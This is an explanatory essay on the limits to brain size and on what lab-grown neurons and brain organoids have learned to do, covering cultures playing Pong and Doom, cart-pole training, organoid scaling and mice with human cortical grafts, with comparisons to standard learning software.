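A ceiling on size requires some measure of what a brain gains and loses as it grows. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, defined intelligence as the amount of stored memory that a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time. A signal reaches the memories by passing from synapse to synapse. If there are M synapses and each element connects to I others, the number of steps is

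P = log M / log I

More connections mean fewer steps but also more fibres, and therefore a larger brain with longer distances. Cochrane and colleagues compared three designs, each with 10¹⁵ synapses:

| Connections per element | Steps | Diameter | Time at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (like a human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
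| 10¹⁵ (every element to every other) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The human-like design is by far the fastest overall, because neither kind of delay dominates. When Cochrane and colleagues varied the number of connections and the speed of the axons, performance peaked at about twice the present human brain volume, and present human performance was 20 to 30% below that peak. The peak was broad, so a somewhat larger or smaller brain would do almost as well.

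Some of the calculation's inputs are crude. For example, it assumes that myelinated fibres fill about 90% of the brain, far above Hofman's figure of 35% for white matter. The definition of intelligence is a bigger problem. It deliberately leaves out how cleverly a brain uses what it retrieves, so two brains with the same memory and delays would count as equally intelligent even if only one of them could do algebra.

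The folds of the cortex impose a second limit. Folding fits a large sheet into a small space and keeps its fibres short, but every fibre that enters or leaves a fold has to pass through its base. Hofman describes a model by Prothero and Sundsten in which this opening is called the "gyral window". A larger brain has more but narrower folds, and the total area of the windows peaks at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice the human volume. Beyond that, the cortex would continue to gain surface area but lose room for the fibres that connect it.

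Hofman derives his own ceiling from the two scaling fits. He subtracts the predicted grey and white matter of the cortex from total brain volume to find the volume left for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. This remainder grows with the brain at first, peaks at 366 cubic centimetres when the whole brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and then shrinks, reaching zero at about 8,750. Hofman concludes that processing power also peaks at about 3,500, because a larger cortex would have less and less support from the rest of the brain. That is plausible, but the model tracks only volumes and does not measure how well the brain thinks.

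### Newer measurements of brain scaling

Hofman's ceiling is also very sensitive to how fast white matter grows relative to grey matter, and later studies have found slower growth. The two fits together imply that white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.26. Ardesch and colleagues found a power of 1.10 across 14 primate species, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.21. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, found 1.16, which they describe as in line with the older theoretical value of 4/3, although it is considerably lower.

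These small differences change the estimated ceiling considerably. For a human brain that is half cortical grey matter and 35% white matter, the room for other structures peaks at about twice the present brain volume with Hofman's exponents, and at about eight times with those from Puxeddu and colleagues. The latter come from a sample of mammals in general, so they may not be right for an enlarged human brain, and nobody has shown that a brain eight times as large would work well. But because the ceiling depends so heavily on the exponents, it is weak evidence that brains could not usefully grow past 3,500 cubic centimetres.

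The broader pattern is better supported. White matter grows at least slightly faster than grey matter in every study, and Ardesch and colleagues confirmed that large primate brains have relatively fewer long connections. These findings support the view of Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, who expects diminishing returns from larger brains and doubts there is a hard limit.

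### Heat and energy

A brain turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, which blood carries away through capillaries that run throughout the tissue. A larger brain with more capillaries can therefore shed more heat. Cochrane and colleagues calculated that the pressure lost to friction would stay below 7.2 kilopascals however large this branching network became, while a human heart supplies about 13. Mammalian hearts can also pump far larger volumes of blood, as those of whales do.

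Cochrane and colleagues concluded that heat alone would probably not limit a human-type brain until it had at least ten times its present diameter, or a thousand times its present volume. Hofman cites the same work for a limit of ten times the present "size", which is a much lower limit if "size" means volume. Blood vessels would become a problem before heat, because their share of the brain doubles whenever its diameter doubles. They now fill about a fourteenth of the brain and would fill about half after three doublings, when it would have roughly 250 times as much working tissue as today. On any of these figures, wiring becomes a problem long before heat does.

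A brain ten times as large as a human's would use about 200 watts if it used the same power per gram. That is twice what a human body uses at rest, but a laboratory could easily supply it.

Energy helps explain why neurons cannot shrink to fit closer together. Spikes depend on ion channels, tiny protein valves in the cell membrane that heat can open at random. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to operate. Neurons instead rely on large numbers of channels, so that one accidental opening has little effect, but a very thin axon has room for only a few. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and the thinnest axons in the cortex are close to that.

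### A limit on a body plan

All three ceilings assume that a larger brain would keep the present primate design. Hofman acknowledges that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve, but the model does not include these possibilities.

The number of neurons a brain can hold depends heavily on its design. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, white matter in rodents grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons in the cortex. Rodent neurons also get larger as the brain grows. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Humans have more neurons than rodents alone might suggest a land animal could have, because most cortical neurons in primates stay small as the brain grows. Whales do not share this trait. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern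 Minke Whale* reports that the whale's cortex is as sparsely packed with neurons as expected for a non-primate with that much grey matter.

No one knows whether another change of this kind is possible. Cochrane and colleagues argue that genetic engineering could not make the brain ten times better at processing information, because it would have to improve the axons, the synapses, the length of the spike and the cooling all at once. This is a good argument against a much faster brain, but a weaker one against a better organised brain, since people with brains of the same size already differ greatly in what they can understand.

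### What tissue outside a body would escape

Tissue in a laboratory does not have to fit inside a skull or pass through a pelvis. A pump could replace the heart if the tissue had vessels to carry the flow, but providing those vessels is seriously difficult in practice. The tissue also would not need the parts of the brain that control breathing or move muscles. This weakens Hofman's ceiling in particular, because it depends on the room left for structures outside the cortex. But the tissue would probably still need some of those structures, since the cerebellum seems to contribute to thinking as well as movement.

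Slow signals would also matter less to a culture in an incubator. Cochrane and colleagues give speed so much weight partly because an animal has to react to threats in time, which a culture would not need to do. By Wen and Chklovskii's formula, a brain with a thousand times as many cortical neurons as ours would take about 0.6 seconds to send a signal across itself. That would be far too slow for catching a ball, but the brain might still make progress on a problem that takes years.

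Engineered neural tissue would keep every limit that comes from the neurons themselves. Its axons would be just as slow and its wiring just as bulky, and each chemical synapse would still add a delay of about two milliseconds. Living neurons are therefore a poor material for a speed superintelligence, especially as signals in electronic circuits travel more than a million times faster than in most axons. If neural tissue ever surpassed people, it would more plausibly do so through size or better organisation.

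Linking many smaller modules is one way to gain size without building a single enormous brain. Large brains already do something similar. Puxeddu and colleagues found that modules in large brains are more compact and more densely wired inside than those in small brains, and that more of the longest connections in large brains run between modules. This organisation eases the constraints on growth but does not remove them, because the connections between modules are still axons.

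Electronic cables could replace the long axons, so the modules could sit far apart with almost no added delay and no white matter between them. The difficulty would be getting enough information through. The human corpus callosum contains about 200 million axons, while the electrode arrays placed under neural tissue typically have thousands or tens of thousands of electrodes. Direct connections seem to matter for thinking. Scientific American describes a 2009 study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and another, of 29 people, in which those with the most direct communication had the best working memory. Both studies found correlations, which may have other causes.

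Poor connections between neural modules need not rule out linking them, since people work together through channels as narrow as speech and writing. Linked modules might form a collective superintelligence and, like groups of people, have an advantage on tasks that can be divided into parts. But each module would first have to be able to learn something useful by itself.

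## What have living neurons in a dish learned to do?

Living neurons in a dish have learned to play very simple games better than chance, usually within minutes. In the most thorough experiment so far, they needed fewer attempts than a standard learning program. But the tasks are far easier than anything an insect does, and in several well-known demonstrations ordinary software did much of the learning.

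### The closed loop and the reservoir

A culture has no eyes or muscles, so researchers connect it to a task through a closed loop like DishBrain's. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a loop. An encoder turns the task's state into electrical pulses, and a decoder counts the cells' spikes in chosen areas and converts the counts into an action. The culture then receives feedback pulses that depend on how well the action worked.

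If x is the state of the task, e the encoder, b the living network and d the decoder, the action is

y = d(b(e(x)))

When e and d stay fixed, only a change in b can produce a real improvement. In that case the culture itself has learned.

The cells can also be useful without learning anything. In reservoir computing, a network transforms each input into a complicated pattern of activity, and ordinary software learns to interpret the pattern. The network only has to respond differently to different inputs. Even ripples in a bucket of water can do this, although the water learns nothing. A good score from a reservoir is therefore weak evidence that neural tissue can acquire new abilities.

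### *Pong* and speech

Closed loops of this kind are more than twenty years old. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early cultures that steered a simulated animal and controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. The idea became famous in 2022 with DishBrain, in which Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs used mouse or human neurons to play a simplified version of *Pong*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* gives the usual figure of about 800,000 cells per culture.

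Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells. The location of the pulses indicated the ball's height, and their rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance. If the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same brief, regular burst. If it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable pulses. This scheme was based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems act to make their input more predictable. If so, the cells should learn to avoid activity that leads to a miss.

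*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* compares 239 sessions with neurons in the full loop against 160 control sessions. In some controls the array held only nutrient medium, in others living cells moved the paddle without information about the ball, and in the rest random numbers moved the paddle. Only the neurons in the full loop had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control group.

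The improvement was real but modest. Human cells began significantly worse than arrays with no cells, so part of their gain was catching up. By the end they still had no significant advantage over those arrays in long rallies (more than three hits in a row). A second experiment tested the feedback by replacing it with silence, or by letting the ball bounce on after a miss. Only cultures with the original feedback improved over a session, and even they did not improve significantly from one day to the next over three days.

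The best-known reservoir made of brain tissue is Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues built from a human brain organoid in 2023. They converted speech recordings into patterns of pulses and recorded how the organoid responded. *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing* reports that the system recognised speech with 78% accuracy when logistic regression, a simple statistical method, interpreted the spikes. According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, accuracy started at about 51% and rose with training, while connections within the organoid also changed, so the tissue may have contributed more than a fixed transformation. But the organoid received no feedback on whether an answer was right, and software learned which response went with which label.

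### Balancing a pole

A rising score in a closed loop does not prove that neurons have learned. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (*Cell Reports*, 2026), Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues point out that even a hydrogel, a lifeless water-filled polymer, has improved at *Pong* when connected to the game. Their experiment compared different kinds of feedback given to the same sort of tissue.

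Robbins and colleagues trained organoids grown from mouse stem cells on cart-pole, a standard test for control programs in which the player pushes a virtual cart left or right to keep a pole on it from falling. They first stimulated individual neurons to find out which influenced which others, then chose two to receive the pole's angle and two to control the cart. Another 5 to 12 neurons received training pulses, but only after the pole had fallen, and only if it had stayed up for less time on average over the last five attempts than over the last twenty.

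The experiment had three conditions. In one, the organoid received no training pulses. In another, the pulses went to five randomly chosen training neurons. In the third, adaptive condition, a reinforcement-learning program, which learns from rewards, chose a pair of neurons based on which pairs had preceded improvements. Ash Robbins compares this program to a coach.

A 15-minute cycle counted as proficient if the organoid reached a balancing time of 20.5 seconds in its better attempts. The threshold came from the top 1% of results from a program that pushed the cart at random. In the 2024 preprint, which covers 16 organoids, the share of proficient cycles was 2.3% without training, 4.4% with random training and 22.8% with adaptive training. It reached 45.4% in separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout.

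UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports a headline result of 46% for adaptive training against 4.5% for random training. The fairer comparison is probably 22.8% against 4.4%, because those adaptive and random cycles alternated within the same experiments. Even then, the random patterns used five neurons and the adaptive ones two, so the conditions differed in the number of neurons as well as in how they were chosen.

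The coach delivered no pulses while the pole was up, so the organoid's own activity balanced it, and the training had evidently changed that activity. But the coach also learned, storing a record in software of which pulses had worked. The organoids themselves retained the training only briefly, and after 45 minutes of rest their performance was back where it had started.

### When software shares the work

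In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. The character wandered, fired its weapon and often died. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that Sean Cole, an independent researcher, combined the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and that the combination did better than the algorithm alone.

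It is hard to tell what the neurons contributed. Unlike in DishBrain, the encoder was a neural network that learned during play which pulses to send, and the decoder that turned spikes into moves could also learn. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, suggests that this software may have learned to play while the neurons were "just riding along".

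Cole answers this in the notes to the code, published as *doom-neuron* by SeanCole02. The decoder in the video was a simple linear function of the spikes, and when Cole replaced the spikes with random ones or with none, the system did not learn. Buntz writes that the game "still plays" under those conditions, which is consistent with Cole's result because a character can move around without improving.

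Cole's test shows that the spikes mattered, but not that the neurons learned. The decoder received all its information about the game through the cells, so replacing their spikes with noise would stop the learning even if the cells only relayed that information. Cole also froze the encoder and still saw improvement, which is better evidence. However, the program's default settings let the decoder learn, so the decoder could have produced the improvement. A stronger test would freeze both the encoder and the decoder, as DishBrain did.

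Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, ran a more informative comparison. At the University of Bristol, they slid a touch sensor on a robotic arm across the 26 Braille letters at five depths, ten times each, making 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. The strength and timing of the touch in each region set the number, length, size and delay of the pulses from its electrode. A standard classifier tried to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode over half a second.

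The classifier identified the letter correctly 61% of the time on average with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for guessing. But it scored 82% when Liu and colleagues gave it the pulse settings directly, without an organoid. The pulses already contained nearly all the information needed to identify the letter, and using three organoids preserved what was partly lost with one.

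The three organoids did have an advantage when Liu and colleagues corrupted half the channels. With one type of random noise, accuracy stayed at 83%, compared with 55% for the pulse settings alone. But the team added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue did not filter it out. Three sets of responses probably helped because they contained overlapping information, and three electronic copies of the signal might have done the same. Liu and colleagues describe the work as a study of encoding and decoding, not a test of organoid learning, since the organoids received no feedback.

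### Searching for settings that work

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, provide the strongest evidence so far that a culture can learn a task. They suspected that earlier results were weak partly because nobody knew which pulses to use, so they tested 1,296 combinations of settings on 26 cultures of human neurons over about 4,000 hours.

The agent had to find food on a six-by-six grid by moving forward, turning left or turning right at each step. Its only information was a signal of −1 if the smell of food was strongest to the left, 0 if straight ahead, and +1 if to the right or behind. The encoder converted this signal into a pulse rate. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses per second, −1 became 4, 0 became 22 and +1 became 40.

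The input electrodes, in the middle of the array, all delivered the same pulses at the same time. Three other regions, equally far from the centre, represented the three moves, and the agent made the move whose region was most active relative to its normal level. The culture therefore had to turn differences in pulse rate at the centre into differences in the location of activity further out. It received regular bursts after a good move, such as one that reached food or brought the agent closer to it, and random pulses after a bad one. The encoder, decoder and feedback rule did not change during a trial.

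The researchers first tried every combination for 30 moves each in 16 cultures, then tested the 64 most promising in a second round with ten cultures. Twelve combinations consistently beat the baselines. All twelve used a minimum rate of 4 pulses per second, a maximum rate between 40 and 80, a current of 2.5 microamps and four time units per move. Fewer than 1% of the combinations worked, which may explain why earlier experiments gave mixed results.

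In the second round, some cultures made 150 moves without a break, and others made the same number in five episodes of 30 with two-minute rests. The best settings scored 3.6 times as much as replayed spontaneous activity without breaks and 5.6 times as much with rests. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the cultures made the move that the smell called for. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

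| Condition | Episode 1 | Episode 3 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 36% | 53% |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| Best settings, moves reassigned | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| Medium without cells | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The last two rows are controls. For the third row, Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best settings and changed which region stood for which move, averaging over the five possible wrong assignments. The improvement disappeared, so it depended on where the activity occurred and not just on how much there was. The medium without cells shows that the electronics could not solve the task alone.

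Swapping only left and right removed just part of the improvement, because the cultures had mainly learned when to go forward. Luck probably also inflates the 53% somewhat, since the best settings were those that scored highest in these same trials. Among the best 10%, the figure rose from 35% to 42%. Settings chosen in the first round also produced learning in different cultures in the second, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation.

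### Faster than a learning program?

Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement-learning program. A DQN trains an artificial network to estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring, and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. This one had a single hidden layer of eight units, and the team tried about 9,500 settings to find the best ones for such a short trial. With the same number of moves, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN in the unbroken session and 1.25 times as high in the five episodes.

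Researchers call this ability to learn from few attempts sample efficiency. Every version of the DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' performance after five episodes. That is a notable result for living tissue, and sample efficiency is useful when attempts are expensive, as with a robot that can break.

It does not show that the cultures were more capable than the DQN. Given up to 1,000 episodes, the DQN caught up with the cultures and, much later, levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score. The cultures were still improving when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

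The task was also very simple. With three possible signals and three possible moves, there are only 3³ = 27 fixed rules for choosing a move from the current signal. One obvious rule works well: turn left at −1, go forward at 0 and turn right at +1. Even the best cultures followed it on only about half their moves. The food appeared in the same sequence of places in every episode, so the experiment did not test whether the cultures could handle a new layout.

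A simpler program could learn so small a problem faster than a DQN by keeping a table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of signal and move, and updating them as it played. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because they wanted to compare the cultures with a network that learns. They also let the DQN learn from each move only once, as the cultures did, whereas a standard DQN stores its experiences and reuses them many times. The result shows that cultures can learn from less data than one kind of artificial network under matched conditions, but not that they outperform the best available software.

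Sample efficiency also measures learning per move, regardless of how long each move takes. At the settings that worked, one move with its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes. A computer can run a DQN this small through thousands of moves in that time.

### Beside animals and ordinary software

Ordinary software far outperforms living neurons on every task in these experiments. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* describes an artificial network that kept a virtual pole upright until the simulator's time limit from ten random starting positions. Programs such as *Gunner* learn to play *Doom*, while Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs says the company's neuron culture plays "a lot like a beginner".

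The cultures do not yet save energy either. Zhou and colleagues measured a median power use of 22.7 watts per unit, where each unit keeps the cells alive and connects them to a computer. A unit supports at most about 200,000 neurons but uses slightly more power than a whole human brain. Most of that power presumably goes to the equipment, so we can infer little from this figure about how efficient the cells themselves are.

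Animals differ from neurons in a dish most clearly in how long they remember. In *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control*, live mice learned to raise the activity of chosen parts of their cortex to earn a reward, and that activity was higher on the ninth day of training than on the first. No dish experiment described here has shown learning that builds up over days. Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "memory" for what their cultures retained between episodes two minutes apart.

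A shortage of neurons cannot be the main reason for this gap. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and follows smells to food, which is essentially the task on the grid. A fruit fly has about 140,000, fewer than the culture that played *Doom*, yet it can fly, court a mate and remember for a day or more that a smell came with an electric shock. Kagan says the *Doom* culture is not "even as complex as an insect". Insects and worms inherit senses, chemical signals for reward and circuits that evolution has shaped for such tasks, while neurons in a dish connect largely at random. David Haussler, one of the leaders of the pole-balancing study, expects lasting learning will probably require organoids that combine several of the brain regions animals use to learn.

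## Could laboratory-grown brain tissue be scaled to human size or beyond?

Nobody has grown brain tissue anywhere near human size. Lius, in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, reports that the largest organoids have one or two million neurons and are about as big as a peppercorn. A human brain has about 43,000 times as many neurons as a two-million-neuron organoid. Producing enough cells is the easy part, since dividing stem cells could multiply 43,000-fold in fewer than 16 doublings. Keeping that many cells alive in one piece and getting them to form something that works like a brain is much harder.

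The Medicine Maker's *Growing a whole brain organoid* quotes a higher figure of six to seven million neurons, from a Johns Hopkins University news article about an organoid that combines several brain regions. In 2023, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues set out in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* to grow organoids of about 10 million cells. Their standard organoids had fewer than 100,000.

| Tissue | Size | Human brain has |
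|---|---|---|
| Standard Johns Hopkins organoid, 2023 | under 100,000 cells | over 860,000 times as many neurons |
| Largest organoids, usual figure | 1 to 2 million neurons | 43,000 to 86,000 times |
| Multi-region organoid | 6 to 7 million neurons | about 13,000 times |
| Organoid intelligence target | about 10 million cells | about 8,600 times |

Even the target is only about a seventh of the number of neurons in a mouse's brain.

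### Oxygen

An organoid in a dish has no blood supply. Oxygen soaks in from the surrounding liquid, and the outer cells use it up before it reaches the inner ones. If the organoid is a ball, the largest radius at which the centre still gets oxygen is

R = √(6DC/q)

where D measures how easily oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface and q is the rate at which the cells consume it. Because of the square root, doubling the oxygen in the liquid increases the radius by only 41%.

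Smirnova and colleagues report that nutrients reach an average depth of about 300 micrometres, beyond which cells starve. Larger organoids therefore develop a dead core. With a living shell 0.3 millimetres thick, a ball 4 millimetres across would be about 39% alive, and a ball with the volume of a human brain would be about 1% alive. The real depth varies with how tightly the cells are packed, but at any plausible depth a ball the size of a human brain would be almost entirely dead. Growth also stalls early. In *Magnetically reshapable 3D multi-electrode arrays of liquid metals for electrophysiological analysis*, cortical organoids passed 3 millimetres by day 60 and barely grew for the next two months.

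A living brain avoids the problem with capillaries, which run within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron. *Brain organoid model systems of neurodegenerative diseases* (Shaikh, Siddique and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to imitate them. Researchers can grow vessel-forming cells together with the neurons, fuse a brain organoid with a separately grown vessel organoid, place the tissue on a chip that pushes fluid through it, or print tissue with channels already inside. All of these methods have to produce tubes that are open from end to end and connected to a pump. Human-sized tissue would need a branching tree of such tubes, from arteries several millimetres wide down to capillaries, and nobody has built one.

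The most convincing blood circulation in brain organoids so far has come from implanting them in animals. Yeager's *Human Brain Organoids Thrive in Mouse Brains* describes a 2018 experiment in which blood flowed through new vessels inside human organoids implanted in mice. *Long-Term Survival and Maturation of Transplanted Cerebral Organoids* (2026) reports grafts that formed vessels with the host and survived for a long period in the mouse cortex. The animal supplies the heart, lungs and vessels, but its skull limits how large the tissue can grow.

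### Growing up slowly

Human neurons mature slowly wherever they grow. Most methods produce cells that resemble those in a second-trimester fetal cortex, according to *Old enough to be a model?*, and The Transmitter's *Five year old human brain organoids aged on schedule* notes that organoid quality usually falls after three or four months. The developmental age of organoids is also hard to determine. *Opportunities and challenges in studying non-coding RNAs using neural organoid models* cites one comparison that matched three-month organoids to a fetal cortex 11 weeks after conception, and another that matched slightly younger organoids to 19 to 24 weeks.

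A Harvard team led by Paola Arlotta has now kept brain organoids alive for more than five years (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2026, *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*). Harvard University says that this was three times the previous record and that each organoid had more than a million cells. Scientific American reports that the team kept some for two more years before ending the experiment. The older organoids acquired gene activity and types of neuron resembling those in the brain shortly before and after birth (Nature Asia, 2026). Neurons died off over the years, though ScienceAlert reports that a growth medium that kept them firing helped to preserve them.

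Brain tissue in a dish can therefore live longer than a few months. But the cells aged on roughly a human schedule, so larger tissue that kept the same pace would take about as long as a child to mature. More mature gene activity also doesn't mean greater ability, and no one has shown that a five-year-old organoid can learn more than a young one.

It may be possible to speed up organoid development. Faravelli and colleagues mixed cells from young and old organoids, and the old progenitors (cells that give rise to neurons) skipped the early stages. According to Nature Asia, these progenitors produced mature types of neuron in two weeks instead of the usual two months. It is unknown whether this method would also speed up the forming and pruning of connections, which takes years in a child's brain.

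Cultures used for computing have shorter lives. Cortical Labs, which made DishBrain, sells a unit called the CL1 and says its neurons last for up to six months. When they die, whatever they have learned is lost, because nobody can read out the strengths of a culture's synapses and write them into a new one. By contrast, a trained artificial neural network is stored as a file that anyone with access can copy exactly.

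### Missing parts and no floor plan

In an embryo, chemical signals spread from particular places, and a cell's position relative to those places helps determine what it becomes. An organoid mostly lacks these signals, and the usual result, according to UC Irvine's *Lab-grown brain models gain a sense of place*, is a patchwork of random regions. *Temporal uncoupling of radial glia lineage progression in cortical organoids* (2026) traced the descendants of the stem cells that build the cortex and found that individual stem cells in organoids produced a narrower range of neurons than they should. It attributes this to missing signals from their surroundings.

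Biologists can add some of the signals themselves. The UC Irvine team used selected chemicals to give some young organoids the character of the front of the cortex and others the character of the back, and confirmed the difference by analysing more than 200,000 cells. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes a device that spreads a signalling molecule through the tissue in a gradient, so that one side develops into cortex and the other into deeper structures. These are steps towards a brain's layout, but a human cortex has well over a hundred distinct areas with specific connections between them.

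Another approach is to grow the regions separately and join them. Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems*, made one organoid for the cerebrum, one for the midbrain and hindbrain, and one containing several kinds of blood-vessel cell. They fused the three in a gel on day 20 and kept the fused organoid until day 60. When they pooled its gene-activity data with data from human embryos and used a computer to sort the pooled data into groups, the organoid's cells appeared in 80% of the groups.

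The 80% figure comes from a comparison with embryos about four to six weeks after conception, when the brain has hardly begun to make the neurons of the cortex. It does not mean that the organoid is close to a complete brain. The fused organoid has many of the components of a very early brain, and its regions kept their separate identities, but this does not establish that they exchange useful signals.

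### No two alike

Organoids also vary. Shaikh and colleagues report large differences between batches and cell lines in organoids grown without guidance, but *Old enough to be a model?* reports that even unguided organoids end up with similar mixtures of cell types. Both may be right, depending on the method and what is measured. Kshirsagar and colleagues checked several marker proteins in organoids from different cell lines and calculated an average reproducibility of 68%. One marker of inhibitory neurons reached 82%, while a marker of vessel cells varied more.

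For medical research, a similar mixture of cells may be good enough. Computing also depends on how the cells connect, which can differ between two organoids with the same mixture. If engineers tried to reach human size by linking 43,000 large organoids, they would have to map the connections in each one before training it, as Robbins and colleagues did for pole-balancing. They would have to repeat the work whenever an organoid died.

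### Getting information in and out

With 200,000 neurons on its array, a CL1 has 59 electrodes, or about one for every 3,400 neurons. Tissue with as many neurons as a human brain would need about 25 million electrodes to match even that ratio. A flat chip also touches only the underside of a round organoid.

Smirnova and colleagues propose growing organoids inside soft, folding shells lined with electrodes, much like the caps that record brain waves from the scalp. They suggest reaching the inside with thin silicon probes called Neuropixels, which neuroscientists already use in mice and rats. One probe with four prongs would put about 500 electrodes inside an organoid 1 millimetre across and record from 384 of them at a time. It would take up about 1.5% of the organoid's volume and come within range of about 14% of its cells. But most neurons are silent most of the time, and Smirnova and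 colleagues say that even the best probes pick up fewer than 1% of the neurons near them. At the same electrode density, tissue of human size would need more than a billion electrodes.

A single large piece of tissue might need relatively few electrodes if it did most of its processing internally. Cochlear implants restore useful hearing with 10 to 22 electrodes because the brain learns to interpret their crude signal. Even a healthy human brain receives everything it sees through about two million nerve fibres, a tiny number compared with its neurons. The number of electrodes matters much more for a system of many linked organoids, because electronics would have to carry the signals that white matter carries in a brain.

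Keeping the tissue alive also takes power. With units like those of Zhou and colleagues, which draw 22.7 watts for up to 200,000 neurons, supporting 86 billion neurons would take 430,000 units and nearly 10 megawatts. That is about half a million times the 20 watts a brain uses, and about a third of the 29.6 megawatts that Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, give for the supercomputer El Capitan. A large tissue could share pumps, heaters and computers, so the real figure might be far lower. But the brain's 20 watts does not show how much power neurons need outside a body, partly because it excludes the heart, lungs and gut that keep a brain alive, all of which a laboratory has to replace.

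### Mice with a cortex of human cells

The largest step towards brain-like human tissue came in September 2026, with tissue that Kaganovsky and colleagues in Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University grew inside mice. They wanted to solve a problem with earlier transplants. Human cells develop about 20 times more slowly than a rodent's, Pașca says in Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*, so the host's neurons take up the space first.

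The team therefore engineered mice that lack about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Soon after the mice were born, it injected about four human cortical organoids, each 30 to 60 days old, into the gap. EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* (2026) reports that scans showed surviving grafts in 86% of 29 mice after two months, and that grafts in another group grew 4.7-fold over the next month. Three months after the transplant, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume in the seven mice the team measured.

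According to *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026), that tissue sent fibres to the thalamus and other deep structures, and it contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that rodents do not have. Waves of activity crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, as they do in a fetal cortex midway through pregnancy. Farahany and Seth compare this activity to an orchestra tuning up. The tissue did not form the layers of a normal cortex.

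The team then compared three groups: ordinary mice, mice without most of their cortex, and mice with human grafts.

| Test | Result in mice with human grafts |
|---|---|
| Remembering explored parts of a Y-shaped maze | above chance, like ordinary mice; mice without a cortex were not |
| Linking two stimuli separated by a gap in time | worse than ordinary mice, and so were mice without a cortex |
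| Exploring a dark chamber | less time in the centre than either other group |
| Walking after oxygen deprivation | impaired, unlike either other group |

The maze result is the most interesting because it suggests that the human tissue restored an ability the mice would otherwise have lost. But according to EconoTimes, the study does not establish that any behaviour depended on the human neurons, or that their electrical activity reached the mouse's own circuits. A stronger test would be to silence the graft and see whether the mice fail the maze. The oxygen result suggests that the graft can affect movement, although a damaged graft could also do this by injuring surrounding tissue.

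Earlier work in rats gives better evidence that such connections can function. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2022) reports that human cells fired when researchers touched the rats' whiskers, and that activating the human cells could drive the rats' behaviour.

None of this made a mouse cleverer than other mice. Pașca reports no new properties, and Farahany and Seth find no sign of abilities that rodents lack. Mouse behaviour is also a rather insensitive test, because mice manage surprisingly well without most of their cortex. Pașca told Live Science that one could not really tell by looking at them. Dunham (2026) reports in *Scientists transplant lab-grown human brain tissue into mice* that Pașca also rejects the phrase "mice with human brains", because the rest of the nervous system is still a mouse's.

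The human tissue was only about as mature as a six-month fetus when the experiment ended, so older grafts might do more. They could not become much larger, because a human brain weighs roughly 3,000 times as much as a mouse's. A pig or a monkey would have more room, but still not enough for a human-sized brain. Pașca considers such experiments much more problematic and sees no justification at this point for putting human organoids into monkeys.

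### Stones and a cathedral

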